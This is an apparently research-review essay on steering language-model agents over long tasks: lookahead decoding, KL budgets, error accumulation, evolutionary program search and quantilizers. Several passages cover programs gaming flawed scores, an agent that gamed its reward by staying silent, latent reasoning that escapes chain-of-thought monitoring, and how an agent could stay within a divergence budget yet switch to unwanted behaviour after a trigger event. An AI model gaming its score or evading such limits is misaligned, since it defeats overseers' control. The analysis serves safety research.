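Another of their tests bears more closely on whether models can tell where a step is leading. They compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of partly completed household tasks in ALFWorld with human ratings. The correlation was 0.13 when the model was given only the steps so far and 0.29 when it was also given the next three. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored the first wrong step much like correct steps, and a clear difference appeared only a few steps later. But giving Llama three further steps barely improved its overall calibration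 error, from 0.332 to 0.323, and its correlation with human labels fell from 0.42 to 0.38.

Their remedy, Predictive-Decoding, is a form of per-step tilting with lookahead. The model generates several continuations, each a few steps long. The method raises the probability of a candidate step if its continuations are likely under the model, samples a step, and repeats from there. Ma and colleagues report improvements of 7.2% on GSM8K and 25.3% on ALFWorld over ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates reasoning and action. On GSM8K, the method also outperformed a version of Monte Carlo tree search by 2.4% with about half the computation.

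External lookahead helped a 2024 model, particularly on household tasks, where an action can be hard to undo, but these gains don't show that the model's own predictions left out later steps. A next-token probability is already the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that begin with that token. Predictive-Decoding changes the target distribution by giving extra weight to steps with individually likely continuations, much as power sampling does.

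### What newer models solve without written reasoning

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do far more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute describes its pre-release tests of new models in Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026). One test required models to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed problems of about 6 minutes at most.

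In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) traced part of this ability to pretraining. They found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some changes to a model's architecture also help. The link to prediction accuracy fits Blondel and colleagues' account, in which a model closer to the minimum of the next-token training loss has more information about the future in its token scores. It also fits the simpler explanation that better-trained models know more and calculate better.

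The new results mean that a short horizon in a model with 7 or 32 billion parameters doesn't show the limits of current models. A model that can internally solve mathematics problems that take a person 40 minutes could plausibly compare several approaches to a bug before writing a word, but the results don't show that it does. The 40 minutes is a measure of difficulty for a person and doesn't show how many moves ahead the model looks. A mathematics problem has a fixed answer, and a model might reach it by recognising a similar problem or by doing several calculations in parallel, without representing any future action of its own. The test also has no environment, so a model doesn't need to anticipate how a program or a user will respond.

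A probe like Tele-Lens could test for planning more directly, but it needs access to a model's internal activations. Outside researchers can run it only on models with public weights, so published evidence about latent planning is likely to lag behind the most capable systems.

### How step size changes what a tilt selects

A model with a short horizon at each token can still have a longer one over a whole turn. Xu and colleagues' models did little better than chance on the counting and loop tasks when they had to answer immediately, but writing out steps let them store intermediate results and build on them. A chain of thought can also contain an explicit plan, such as a list of possible causes for a crash and the order in which to check them. Wang and colleagues, who criticize step-by-step reasoning, regard such text as another form of greedy scoring, but a developer who scores whole turns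 does not need each token to be a good choice in itself.

If a step is a whole turn, the tilt multiplies the probability of the complete turn by exp(score/β) and normalises once, regardless of the turn's length. Within each turn this is the same as whole-episode tilting, so tilting on immediate reward is short-sighted only about effects on later turns.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose a bug-fixing agent's turn consists of two tokens. The first chooses a plan, either to patch over the error or to diagnose its cause. The second completes an edit. The reference policy picks the patch with probability 0.8, and a patch never passes the tests. It diagnoses with probability 0.2, and its edit then passes half the time. The tests run at the end of the turn and give a reward of 1 if the code passes. With β = 0.25, the results are:

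| Method | Probability of diagnosing | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Each token scored on immediate reward | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Whole turn scored on immediate reward | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Each token scored on immediate reward plus V_soft | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Scoring each token on immediate reward leaves the choice of plan unchanged, because the first token gets no reward either way. The tilt improves only the edit that follows a diagnosis, so even an infinitely strong tilt could not raise the chance of passing above 0.20. Scoring the whole turn multiplies the weight of every successful turn by e⁴, or about 55, and each successful turn includes the choice to diagnose. The last row matches whole-turn scoring because it adds the missing future value to each token's score.

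Part of the difference arises because the turn-level tilt moves the policy further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 1.58 nats compared with 0.12 for the token-level tilt. If the developer sets β to about 0.82, which lowers the turn-level divergence to 0.12 nats, the chance of passing is 0.27. That is still higher than 0.20, but the more important difference is that the turn-level agent can keep improving with a stronger tilt.

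If the same two choices fall in separate turns, with the agent choosing a plan in one turn and editing the code in the next, scoring each turn on immediate reward leaves the plan unchanged, and the chance of passing is again 0.20. The task, the model and the reward are the same as before, and only the boundary between turns has moved. Whether scoring on immediate reward is harmfully short-sighted therefore depends on whether a choice and the reward it leads to fall within the same step.

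Developers can approximate a turn-level tilt by having the model draft several versions of each turn and keeping the best. In the example, eight drafts have a 57% chance of including one that passes. This works only if one of the drafts contains a good plan. If the reference policy chose to diagnose only once in a hundred drafts, the chance would be about 4%. The search also gets harder when longer turns contain many separate decisions, for the same reason that sampling complete episodes takes a lot of compute.

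A written plan can also affect later turns if it stays in the text the model reads. Suppose an agent writes a good plan in its first turn with probability 0.2. It then stays on track in each of the next nine turns with probability 0.98 if it has the plan in view, and 0.8 if it doesn't. Without steering, the agent completes the task 27% of the time. Steering it to write the plan with probability 0.5 increases the completion rate to 48%, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.22 nats, all of it in the first turn. The later turns need no steering because the reference policy already tends to follow a plan it has written.

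The first turn still needs a score that favours the plan. A developer who rewards passing tests would give the planning turn no reward, and one who rewards visible progress might prefer a turn that starts editing at once. A grader that predicts how useful the plan will be can make the plan more likely, but the grader's score is then a value estimate rather than immediate reward.

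## How feedback from the environment corrects and accumulates choices

An agent with no value estimate and no long internal plan can still finish a long task if the environment keeps its progress and shows what remains. A bug-fixing agent, for example, then needs only a good next edit at each step, and a score based on immediate reward can make that edit more likely.

### Turning a distant goal into near ones

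Suppose a program fails ten tests and the agent has 20 turns to fix it. In each turn, the reference policy gets one more test to pass with probability 0.3 and otherwise changes nothing. Without steering, the agent passes all ten about 5% of the time. If the developer gives a reward of 1 for each newly passing test and tilts each turn on that reward with β = 1, the chance of progress in a turn rises from 0.30 to 0.54, and the chance of passing all ten rises to 72%.

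This works because each fix stays in the code. If the agent had to make all ten fixes in ten consecutive turns and start over after any failure, the same tilt would give it about a 1 in 490 chance per attempt.

The reward here is the increase in the number of passing tests, so that number acts as a potential in the reward-shaping sense. The test suite thus provides a rough value estimate without training. Feedback also helps without a score, because the test output becomes part of the history, and an error message there changes which edits the reference policy proposes.

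A record in the environment can also reduce what an agent must remember. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, a folded page corner shows a reader that she has already been at that page. The paper proves that a history containing an artifact can omit at least one observation without losing any information about what comes next.

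In one experiment, simple agents learned to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. An agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights that could not. The path led to the goal, so it gave the agent directions as well as serving as a memory. Another experiment, in which a path formed as the agent moved, also gave evidence that agents can rely on such traces. These agents are far simpler than language models, but a language agent's files and notes can serve the same purpose.

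### The arithmetic of reliability

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve for the length at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step lets it complete a task ten times as long.

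The formula shows how much a mild tilt can achieve when the score identifies the right action. If the right action scores 1, the wrong one scores 0 and β = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of the right action by 2.72. Accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.63%, and the task length that the agent completes half the time rises from 69 steps to 187.

Correcting errors has a similar effect. The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If test results let an agent with 99% accuracy repair nine out of ten mistakes, it fails as rarely as one with 99.9% accuracy and also reaches 693 steps, not counting the extra work of the repairs.

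### Errors that stay in the record

Real models depart from the formula's other assumption, that accuracy stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy fell as the runs went on. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would have produced the same failure rate.

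To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. This is probably because models learn to continue text in the way it has gone so far, and another error is a natural continuation of a history full of errors.

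Qwen3 models trained to think before answering resisted the effect, keeping a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks rather than to continue text, or because the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Reasoning also helped models do more in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432, while large models that answered without written reasoning could add up no more than six. All these models date from 2025, so the counts are weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

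Deleting old turns from the history also reduced self-conditioning, but that remedy suits this task because only the latest total matters. Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled their context, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the checks.

The transcript in this task preserves every total but gives no feedback on which ones are wrong. The task is therefore a better model of an agent that relies on unchecked notes than of one that runs tests. But feedback doesn't always prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. They caution that judging individual steps in such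 runs is subjective.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that keeps old errors out of view and removes most new ones. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. Each model call received only the information needed for one move and returned the move and the new position. The system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

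p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. With k = 4, the chance is 99%. The real system finished the puzzle without an error.

The system reached a distant goal through a million local choices, none of which required planning beyond the next move. However, its designers had divided the task into steps in advance. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most samples share. Majority voting helped only slightly when Sinha and colleagues tried it on their addition task with the earlier answers still in the model's context.

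### Training on single steps or on chains

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argue in *h1* that training an agent to be more accurate at each step is not enough to make it reliable over long tasks, although the reliability formula seems to imply that it is. They chained school arithmetic problems from GSM8K so that the answer to one problem supplied a number in the next. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.7% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%.

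The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final answer. The table shows the percentage of chains it solved after different kinds of training.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
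| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Training on single problems alone raised accuracy on those problems by four points but barely improved it on chains of five. The curriculum, which moved to longer chains in stages, nearly tripled accuracy on chains of five. The model trained this way also solved 2.2% of chains of eight, which were longer than any in training, while the original model solved none.

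Motwani and colleagues explain the results with a second kind of reliability. If s_j is the probability that everything is correct through problem j, then

s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1)

where p is accuracy on a single problem and σ_j covers skills that matter only in a chain, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The table implies that σ_2 was 0.51 before training and 0.79 after the curriculum. That increase accounts for most of the improvement on chains of two, since p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86.

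Some of the initial shortfall may instead arise because inserting one problem's answer into the next can produce strange numbers. These may make a problem harder even for a model that tracks its answers perfectly.

The model also had to write the whole chain in one response, with no sign of whether an intermediate answer was right. By contrast, single-turn training worked well for Chen and colleagues' programming models, which received a failed test after each attempt. Single-step training is therefore more likely to be enough when the environment reveals errors and a bad attempt does little lasting damage. A model that must carry every intermediate result in its own text also needs practice doing so.

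### Keeping the best of many proposals

In evolutionary program search, progress accumulates almost entirely outside the model. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, an early example, used small language models to rewrite a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve*, rewrites whole files with stronger models and needs only thousands (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

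AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. It picks one program and prompts a language model to change it, including some other earlier programs in the prompt. It then runs the changed program, scores it and adds it to the database. Each step is one proposed change, and the score measures only how good the program is now. But the search isn't purely greedy, because the database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

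The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. One set of changes to a matrix multiplication program took 15 successive mutations. If one proposal in a hundred contained the next useful change, a search that kept each change would need about 1,500 proposals to collect all 15. If the changes were independent, a single proposal would have a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of containing all 15.

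In this process, progress over many steps comes from memory and selection rather than from any single proposal. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the model needs no training on the target problem. Novikov and colleagues tested the importance of memory by giving the model the same initial program every time, and performance fell substantially on both tasks they tried.

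*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by also saving the solutions that the programs find. The researchers lowered the best upper bound on ω, the exponent that describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply large matrices grows with their size, from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of the improvement came from an optimisation method they designed, and the other 40% from using AlphaEvolve to improve that method. Each new version of the program started from the best solution its parent had found, so it didn't have to repeat the earlier search.

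Accumulation doesn't explain every success of this kind. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. The first method generated programs independently, with no memory of earlier ones, and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

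The gap was much larger on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, the two simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni and colleagues note that models tend to build a solution from scratch here instead of extending a known one, so iteration should help. But AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget. The setup around the search matters a lot too. On another problem, a better mathematical formulation written by people improved the result more than any of the search methods had.

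In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 search runs of 100 iterations each, using four systems. The typical winning program was only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming, and most proposals led to no progress. About 30% of the lines that models added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier, so the systems were storing old work without using it to avoid repetition.

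Later edits often did little more than adjust numbers. The researchers automatically tuned the numerical settings of 15 programs from the middle of mathematics runs, using 24 evaluations for each. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. Selection did accumulate improvements, but a few early changes to a program's structure may matter more than the length of the search suggests.

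### When feedback does not help

Feedback can correct only mistakes that the agent can undo. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing permanent damage, the agent has at most about a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, however well it repairs its other errors. The first-move traps in Wang and colleagues' experiments were often irreversible. Program search avoids the problem because a bad proposal leaves its parent program unchanged in the database. An agent that deletes records has no such protection unless it can try its actions on a copy first.

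When feedback comes late, even reversible mistakes can force an agent to repeat many steps. Suppose a task takes 500 steps, the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right, and a reliable test shows whether all the work since the last check is correct. If the test fails, the agent returns to the last check and repeats the work. It needs about 550 steps on average if it tests every 10 steps, and about 1,370 if it tests every 100. If it can test only at the end, it needs about 76,000.

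Training has the same difficulty. Motwani and colleagues prove, under a simplified model, that the number of runs needed for a useful training update grows exponentially with the length of the task when reward comes only at the end. With a curriculum or a reward at every step, the number grows only in proportion to the length.

A misleading score can be worse than a late one, because selection keeps any change that scores well and builds on it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes programs that got falsely high scores by returning an unexpected type of value. Pelleriti and colleagues found a subtler form of this problem in programming contests, where the search uses a public score but hidden tests decide the result. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public score on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved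 its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system gained 1,606.

Noise can mislead a search in the same way. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for better ways to combine model calls on competition mathematics. These searches scored each design using only three evaluations. When the researchers evaluated the winning designs ten times, their scores were lower than the original ones. The winning designs also did worse on new problems than a simple majority vote. Proposing more designs doesn't solve this problem, because the highest score is more likely to be due to luck when it is chosen from many noisy scores.

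## How much selection small tilts add up to

In program search, small improvements accumulate because a database stores them. Within a single episode, KL divergence measures the total of an agent's small tilts, because the episode's divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step. This total limits how far the tilts can shift outcomes. Whether the agent gets near that limit depends on whether its score favours the outcome in question.

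### Adding up the steps

The probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. If we divide the tilted agent's probability by the reference policy's, the responses cancel, because the environment reacts to an action in the same way under both policies. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, and averaging over the tilted agent's episodes gives

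KL(episode) = E_π[KL_1(s_1) + … + KL_T(s_T)]

where KL_t(s_t) is the divergence between the two policies' choices at step t after history s_t. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this chain rule to measure how far a trained policy strays from its teacher over complete episodes. The rule works for any step size, so the divergences of the tokens in a turn add up to the divergence of the turn.

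The average covers only histories that the tilted agent reaches. In the earlier choice between A and B, whole-episode tilting with β = 1 uses 0.39 nats on the first choice and 0.60 on the second, but the agent reaches the second choice only 91% of the time, so the total is 0.39 + 0.91 · 0.60 = 0.94 nats.

For per-step tilting, β limits the sum. If the scores available at a step differ by at most Δ, the divergence at that step is at most Δ²/(8β²), so an episode of T steps costs at most

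T · Δ² / (8β²)

With scores between 0 and 1, β = 1 and 50 turns, the limit is 6.25 nats. To keep the limit constant as tasks get longer, a developer has to raise β in proportion to the square root of the number of turns.

### A biased coin and ten exact choices

Suppose an agent flips a coin 1,000 times and gets a reward of 1 for each head. Tilting each flip on immediate reward with β = 5 raises the chance of heads from 0.50 to 0.55. Each flip costs

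0.55 · ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.50) = 0.005 nats

and the whole episode costs 5.0 nats. The tilted agent averages 550 heads. A fair coin gives 550 or more in roughly one run in 1,000, but the tilted coin does so about half the time.

No other change of 5 nats would produce noticeably more heads. The number of heads from a fair coin has a standard deviation of 15.8, so the limit σ√(2K) from Aouad and colleagues allows a gain of 15.8 · √10 = 50 heads, which the tilt achieves. The flips are independent and count equally, so tilting each one is the same as tilting the whole episode. Over longer episodes, even smaller tilts are enough. Raising the probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.5016 for a million flips is also a change of 5 nats, and a surplus of heads that would be equally rare with a fair coin then occurs about half the time.

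Suppose the agent must make ten binary choices correctly. The reference policy picks each option with probability one half, and the only reward comes from a test after the tenth choice. As in bug fixing, tilting on immediate reward leaves the choices unchanged, so the agent succeeds in 1 of 1,024 attempts on average. If the reward came with the tenth choice, the strongest tilt would raise this only to 1 in 512. Whole-episode tilting can make success nearly certain, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 nats.

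| Steering | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that all ten choices are right |
|---|---|---|
| None, or immediate reward | 0 | 0.1% |
| Right option raised to 0.55 at every choice | 0.05 | 0.25% |
| Right option raised to 0.952 at every choice | 5.0 | 61% |
| Whole-episode tilting | 5.0 | 79% |
| Whole-episode tilting, strongest | 6.9 | 100% |

The third and fourth rows have the same divergence from the reference policy, but spreading it evenly wastes some of it. After one wrong choice the agent can no longer succeed, so whole-episode tilting returns to the reference policy and diverges only while success is still possible.

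The two tasks need budgets of similar size, but only the coin's immediate reward shows the agent which way to tilt. In the ten-choice task, the agent would need a value estimate for that. The ten-choice task also fails after a single mistake. Shifting each step's probability to 0.55 gives the agent an even chance of reaching 550 heads, but only about a 1 in 395 chance of getting all ten choices right.

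### Capping the selection with a quantilizer

The same arithmetic matters to researchers who want to limit selection because they distrust the score. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It ranks the reference policy's options by score and samples from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q = 0.1), in proportion to their probabilities under that policy.

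An option in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and an option outside it becomes impossible. Suppose each option a also carries a hidden cost c(a), which the score leaves out and which is never negative. Since no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q,

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_ref[c]

MIRI's *New paper* explains that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if developers don't know what the cost is.

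Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. A guarantee that covers every possible harm must hold even when only one option is harmful, so no option's probability can exceed 1/q times its reference probability. Within that limit, an agent maximizes its expected score by giving the highest-scoring options as much probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

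This cap is much stricter than a limit on KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.0067 has a divergence of ln(1/q) = 5 nats, and it can make an accident with a reference probability of one in a million at most 148 times as likely. An agent limited only to 5 nats could make the same accident happen 41% of the time. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so an agent can put its whole budget into one outcome. In general, a budget of K nats lets an outcome with reference probability p₀ reach a probability of at most

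(K + ln 2) / ln(1/p₀)

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on whole episodes. People recorded themselves driving a simulated car out of a valley, making a simulated robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each task, the score was a flawed measure of performance. The hopping robot, for example, scored points for leaning forward, which it could do by falling over. Carey ranked the recorded episodes by score, kept the top fraction, and trained networks to imitate them. Selection happened once per episode, although the trained policy acted one step at a time.

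In all three tasks, reinforcement learning on the flawed score gave high scores but poor true performance, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of all the episodes at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

Pinball was the only task for which Carey's theory gave a guarantee. If the hidden part of performance can only be a penalty, and it lowers the human players' performance by k on average, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be a large bonus, because large bonuses and penalties may cancel out in the players' average, and the quantilizer may select only the penalties. The disappointing pinball result may be partly due to a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 episodes is about four episodes.

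### Why repeating a quantilizer weakens the cap

An agent that quantilizes afresh at every step multiplies the caps together. The probability of an episode is the product of its step probabilities, each of which is at most 1/q times the reference, so

P(episode) ≤ (1/q)^T · π_ref(episode)

With q = 0.5, the agent avoids the worse half of its options at each step. After 20 steps the cap is 2²⁰, or about a million. The agent always chooses all 20 actions from the better half, which the reference policy does in about one episode in a million. If the reference policy causes some disaster once in ten million episodes, the repeated quantilizer could cause it in one episode out of ten. Keeping the total cap at 2 over 20 steps would require q = 0.966, which rules out only the worst 3.4% of options at each step.

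Taylor herself warned about this, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. In one of her examples, an agent plays two games, names a number between 0 and 1 in each, and earns that number. The reference policy picks uniformly. Quantilizing the pair of games with q = 1/8 means picking a random pair with a sum of at least 1.5. Quantilizing each game separately means picking two random numbers that are both at least 0.875. If all the hidden cost lies where both numbers are at least 0.875, the expected cost is 64 times the reference policy's for the separate version and at most 8 times for the joint version. The separate version also earns more, 1.875 on average against 1.667, because it selects more strongly.

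The problem goes away if the games are independent and the hidden cost of the series is the sum of a cost for each game. Each of those costs rises by a factor of at most 1/q, so their sum does too. But Taylor gave a reason not to rely on this, using the example of a trading program that buys or sells one share each minute, with a reference policy that does each half the time. Another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the resulting file as a program. A sequence of trades could then spell out dangerous software even though no single trade was more than twice as likely as under the reference policy.

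The trading example is contrived, but writing code already has this structure. A language model builds a program one token at a time, and whether the program does harm depends on how the tokens combine. A cap on each token's probability therefore gives little assurance that the finished program is harmless.

Vanessa Kosoy worked out a version for sequential decisions in 2018, one of the proposals that LessWrong's *Quantilization* page collects. She assumed that the hidden cost attaches to individual states of the environment and adds up over time. Let Z(s) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. Kosoy's agent picks the policy that maximises

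E[reward] − η · max_s Z_π(s)/Z_ref(s)

where η sets how much hidden cost the designer fears. The agent pays for the largest factor by which it visits any state more often than the reference policy does. This factor doesn't automatically multiply with each step, so the agent can choose well many times in a row as long as it doesn't crowd into states that the reference policy rarely visits.

Kosoy also proved that a computer can find the best such policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. That helps when the environment has a manageable number of states. But a language agent's choices can depend on its entire history, and if each history counts as a separate state, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The limit on visits to final states then becomes a limit on the probability of complete episodes, which is the same as whole-episode quantilization.

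In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied a related problem in which some states report a false reward. Their agent picks at random among policies that each collect reward from many states, so a few corrupt states can account for only a small part of the total. If 200 states contribute equally to an average observed reward of 0.8 and 10 of them are corrupt, the true average is at least 0.95 · 0.8 = 0.76. The guarantee weakens when the agent spends much time travelling between high-reward states, because each of them then contributes little. It still rules out the worst case, which their result for ordinary reward maximisers does not.

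### A lifetime budget around an imitator

A limit on an agent's total KL divergence from the reference policy over its lifetime does not grow with the number of steps. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a limit can still fail when the reference policy is a learned imitation of trusted people, because the agent may stay close to the imitation and yet do things those people never would.

Part of the difficulty is that two policies can each have a small KL divergence from a third, while one still has a large divergence from the other. Suppose trusted people never take some action, a model of them gives it a small probability, and an agent matches the model exactly. The agent's divergence from the model is zero and the people's is tiny, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

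Their theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, which mixes the predictions of every computer program that might describe the behaviour of the people it imitates. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and programs that predict the observed behaviour well gain weight. For any goal, once any event happens for the first time, there is a policy that comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable result and whose total KL divergence from the imitator over all later steps stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends on how many bits of code are needed to describe the goal, the event and a number that sets the target level of success.

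The proof pairs every program in the mixture with a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then switches to the near-optimal policy. If the switch takes n extra bits of code, the twin starts with about 2⁻ⁿ of the original's weight. Data from before the event can't change that ratio, because both programs made the same predictions about it. When the event happens, the twins together hold at least about 2⁻ⁿ of the imitator's total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of near-optimal actions at least that fraction of the probability the near-optimal policy gives it. The KL divergence is therefore at most n · ln 2 nats, however long the sequence is.

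A small example shows why total selection can level off as a task gets longer. Suppose an imitator gives a weight of 1/1,024 to "always pick option A" and the remaining weight to a fair coin. Always picking A takes 6.24 nats of selection over 10 steps, 6.93 over 20, and still 6.93 over 1,000. Each A raises the probability the imitator assigns to another A, so later choices add almost nothing to the total. If the imitator instead gave A even odds at every step, 1,000 such choices would take 693 nats.

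Simple behaviour therefore takes little selection. According to a related 2021 argument collected on LessWrong, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only about n bits. Twenty nats is about 29 bits, which can be enough to specify a short rule that governs a very long episode.

More training data helps little. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound on KL divergence, and it matters only because more data leaves fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, the arrival of step 10¹⁰⁰ is unprecedented until it happens and takes only a few symbols to describe. An agent that can wait can imitate people until such an event, adding no KL divergence, and then use all the divergence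 it is allowed.

The theorem shows that these policies exist and are close to the imitator. Training an agent on its lifetime return gives it an incentive to find one. An agent tilted on immediate reward would adopt one only if immediate reward favoured the switch, or if the reference policy started the pattern on its own.

### The silent teacher's budget

The teacher experiment tested this argument on the language model Mixtral, which served as the reference policy and also wrote the student's lines. The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing and also switched from double to single spacing, which used nats only once, to fit more exchanges into the episode. The agent with 10 nats had too few to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it still used almost all of them to make empty replies more likely, and it sometimes succeeded.

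Ten nats is a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it.

They then doubled the episodes from 256 tokens to 512 without changing the total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, because more of each episode came after the switch. They advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

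GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually rated the less optimised teacher higher. It rated the unsteered model above the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of pairs and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent above the 20-nat agent in 82.3%.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a real language model can come to treat a strange but repetitive pattern as normal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal imitator is unrealistic, and that their model and training were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The theory also assumes that near-optimal behaviour is simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is simple for an unrelated reason, so its success doesn't test that assumption. The evidence comes from six agents trained on a single task, after the researchers discarded a seventh that earned much less reward.

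The proposed remedy is to replace the reference policy with a pessimistic imitator, which considers every model of the trusted people that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent within K nats of this imitator is also within K nats of the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, and keeping an agent close to human behaviour may also limit how far it can surpass human performance.

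### What each kind of budget guarantees

For an agent that works through 1,000 episodes of 50 turns each, the table shows the largest KL divergence, in nats, that each of three limits allows.

| Limit | In one turn | In one episode | In all 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats per turn | 0.1 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 5 nats per episode | 5 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 5 nats per lifetime | 5 | 5 | 5 |

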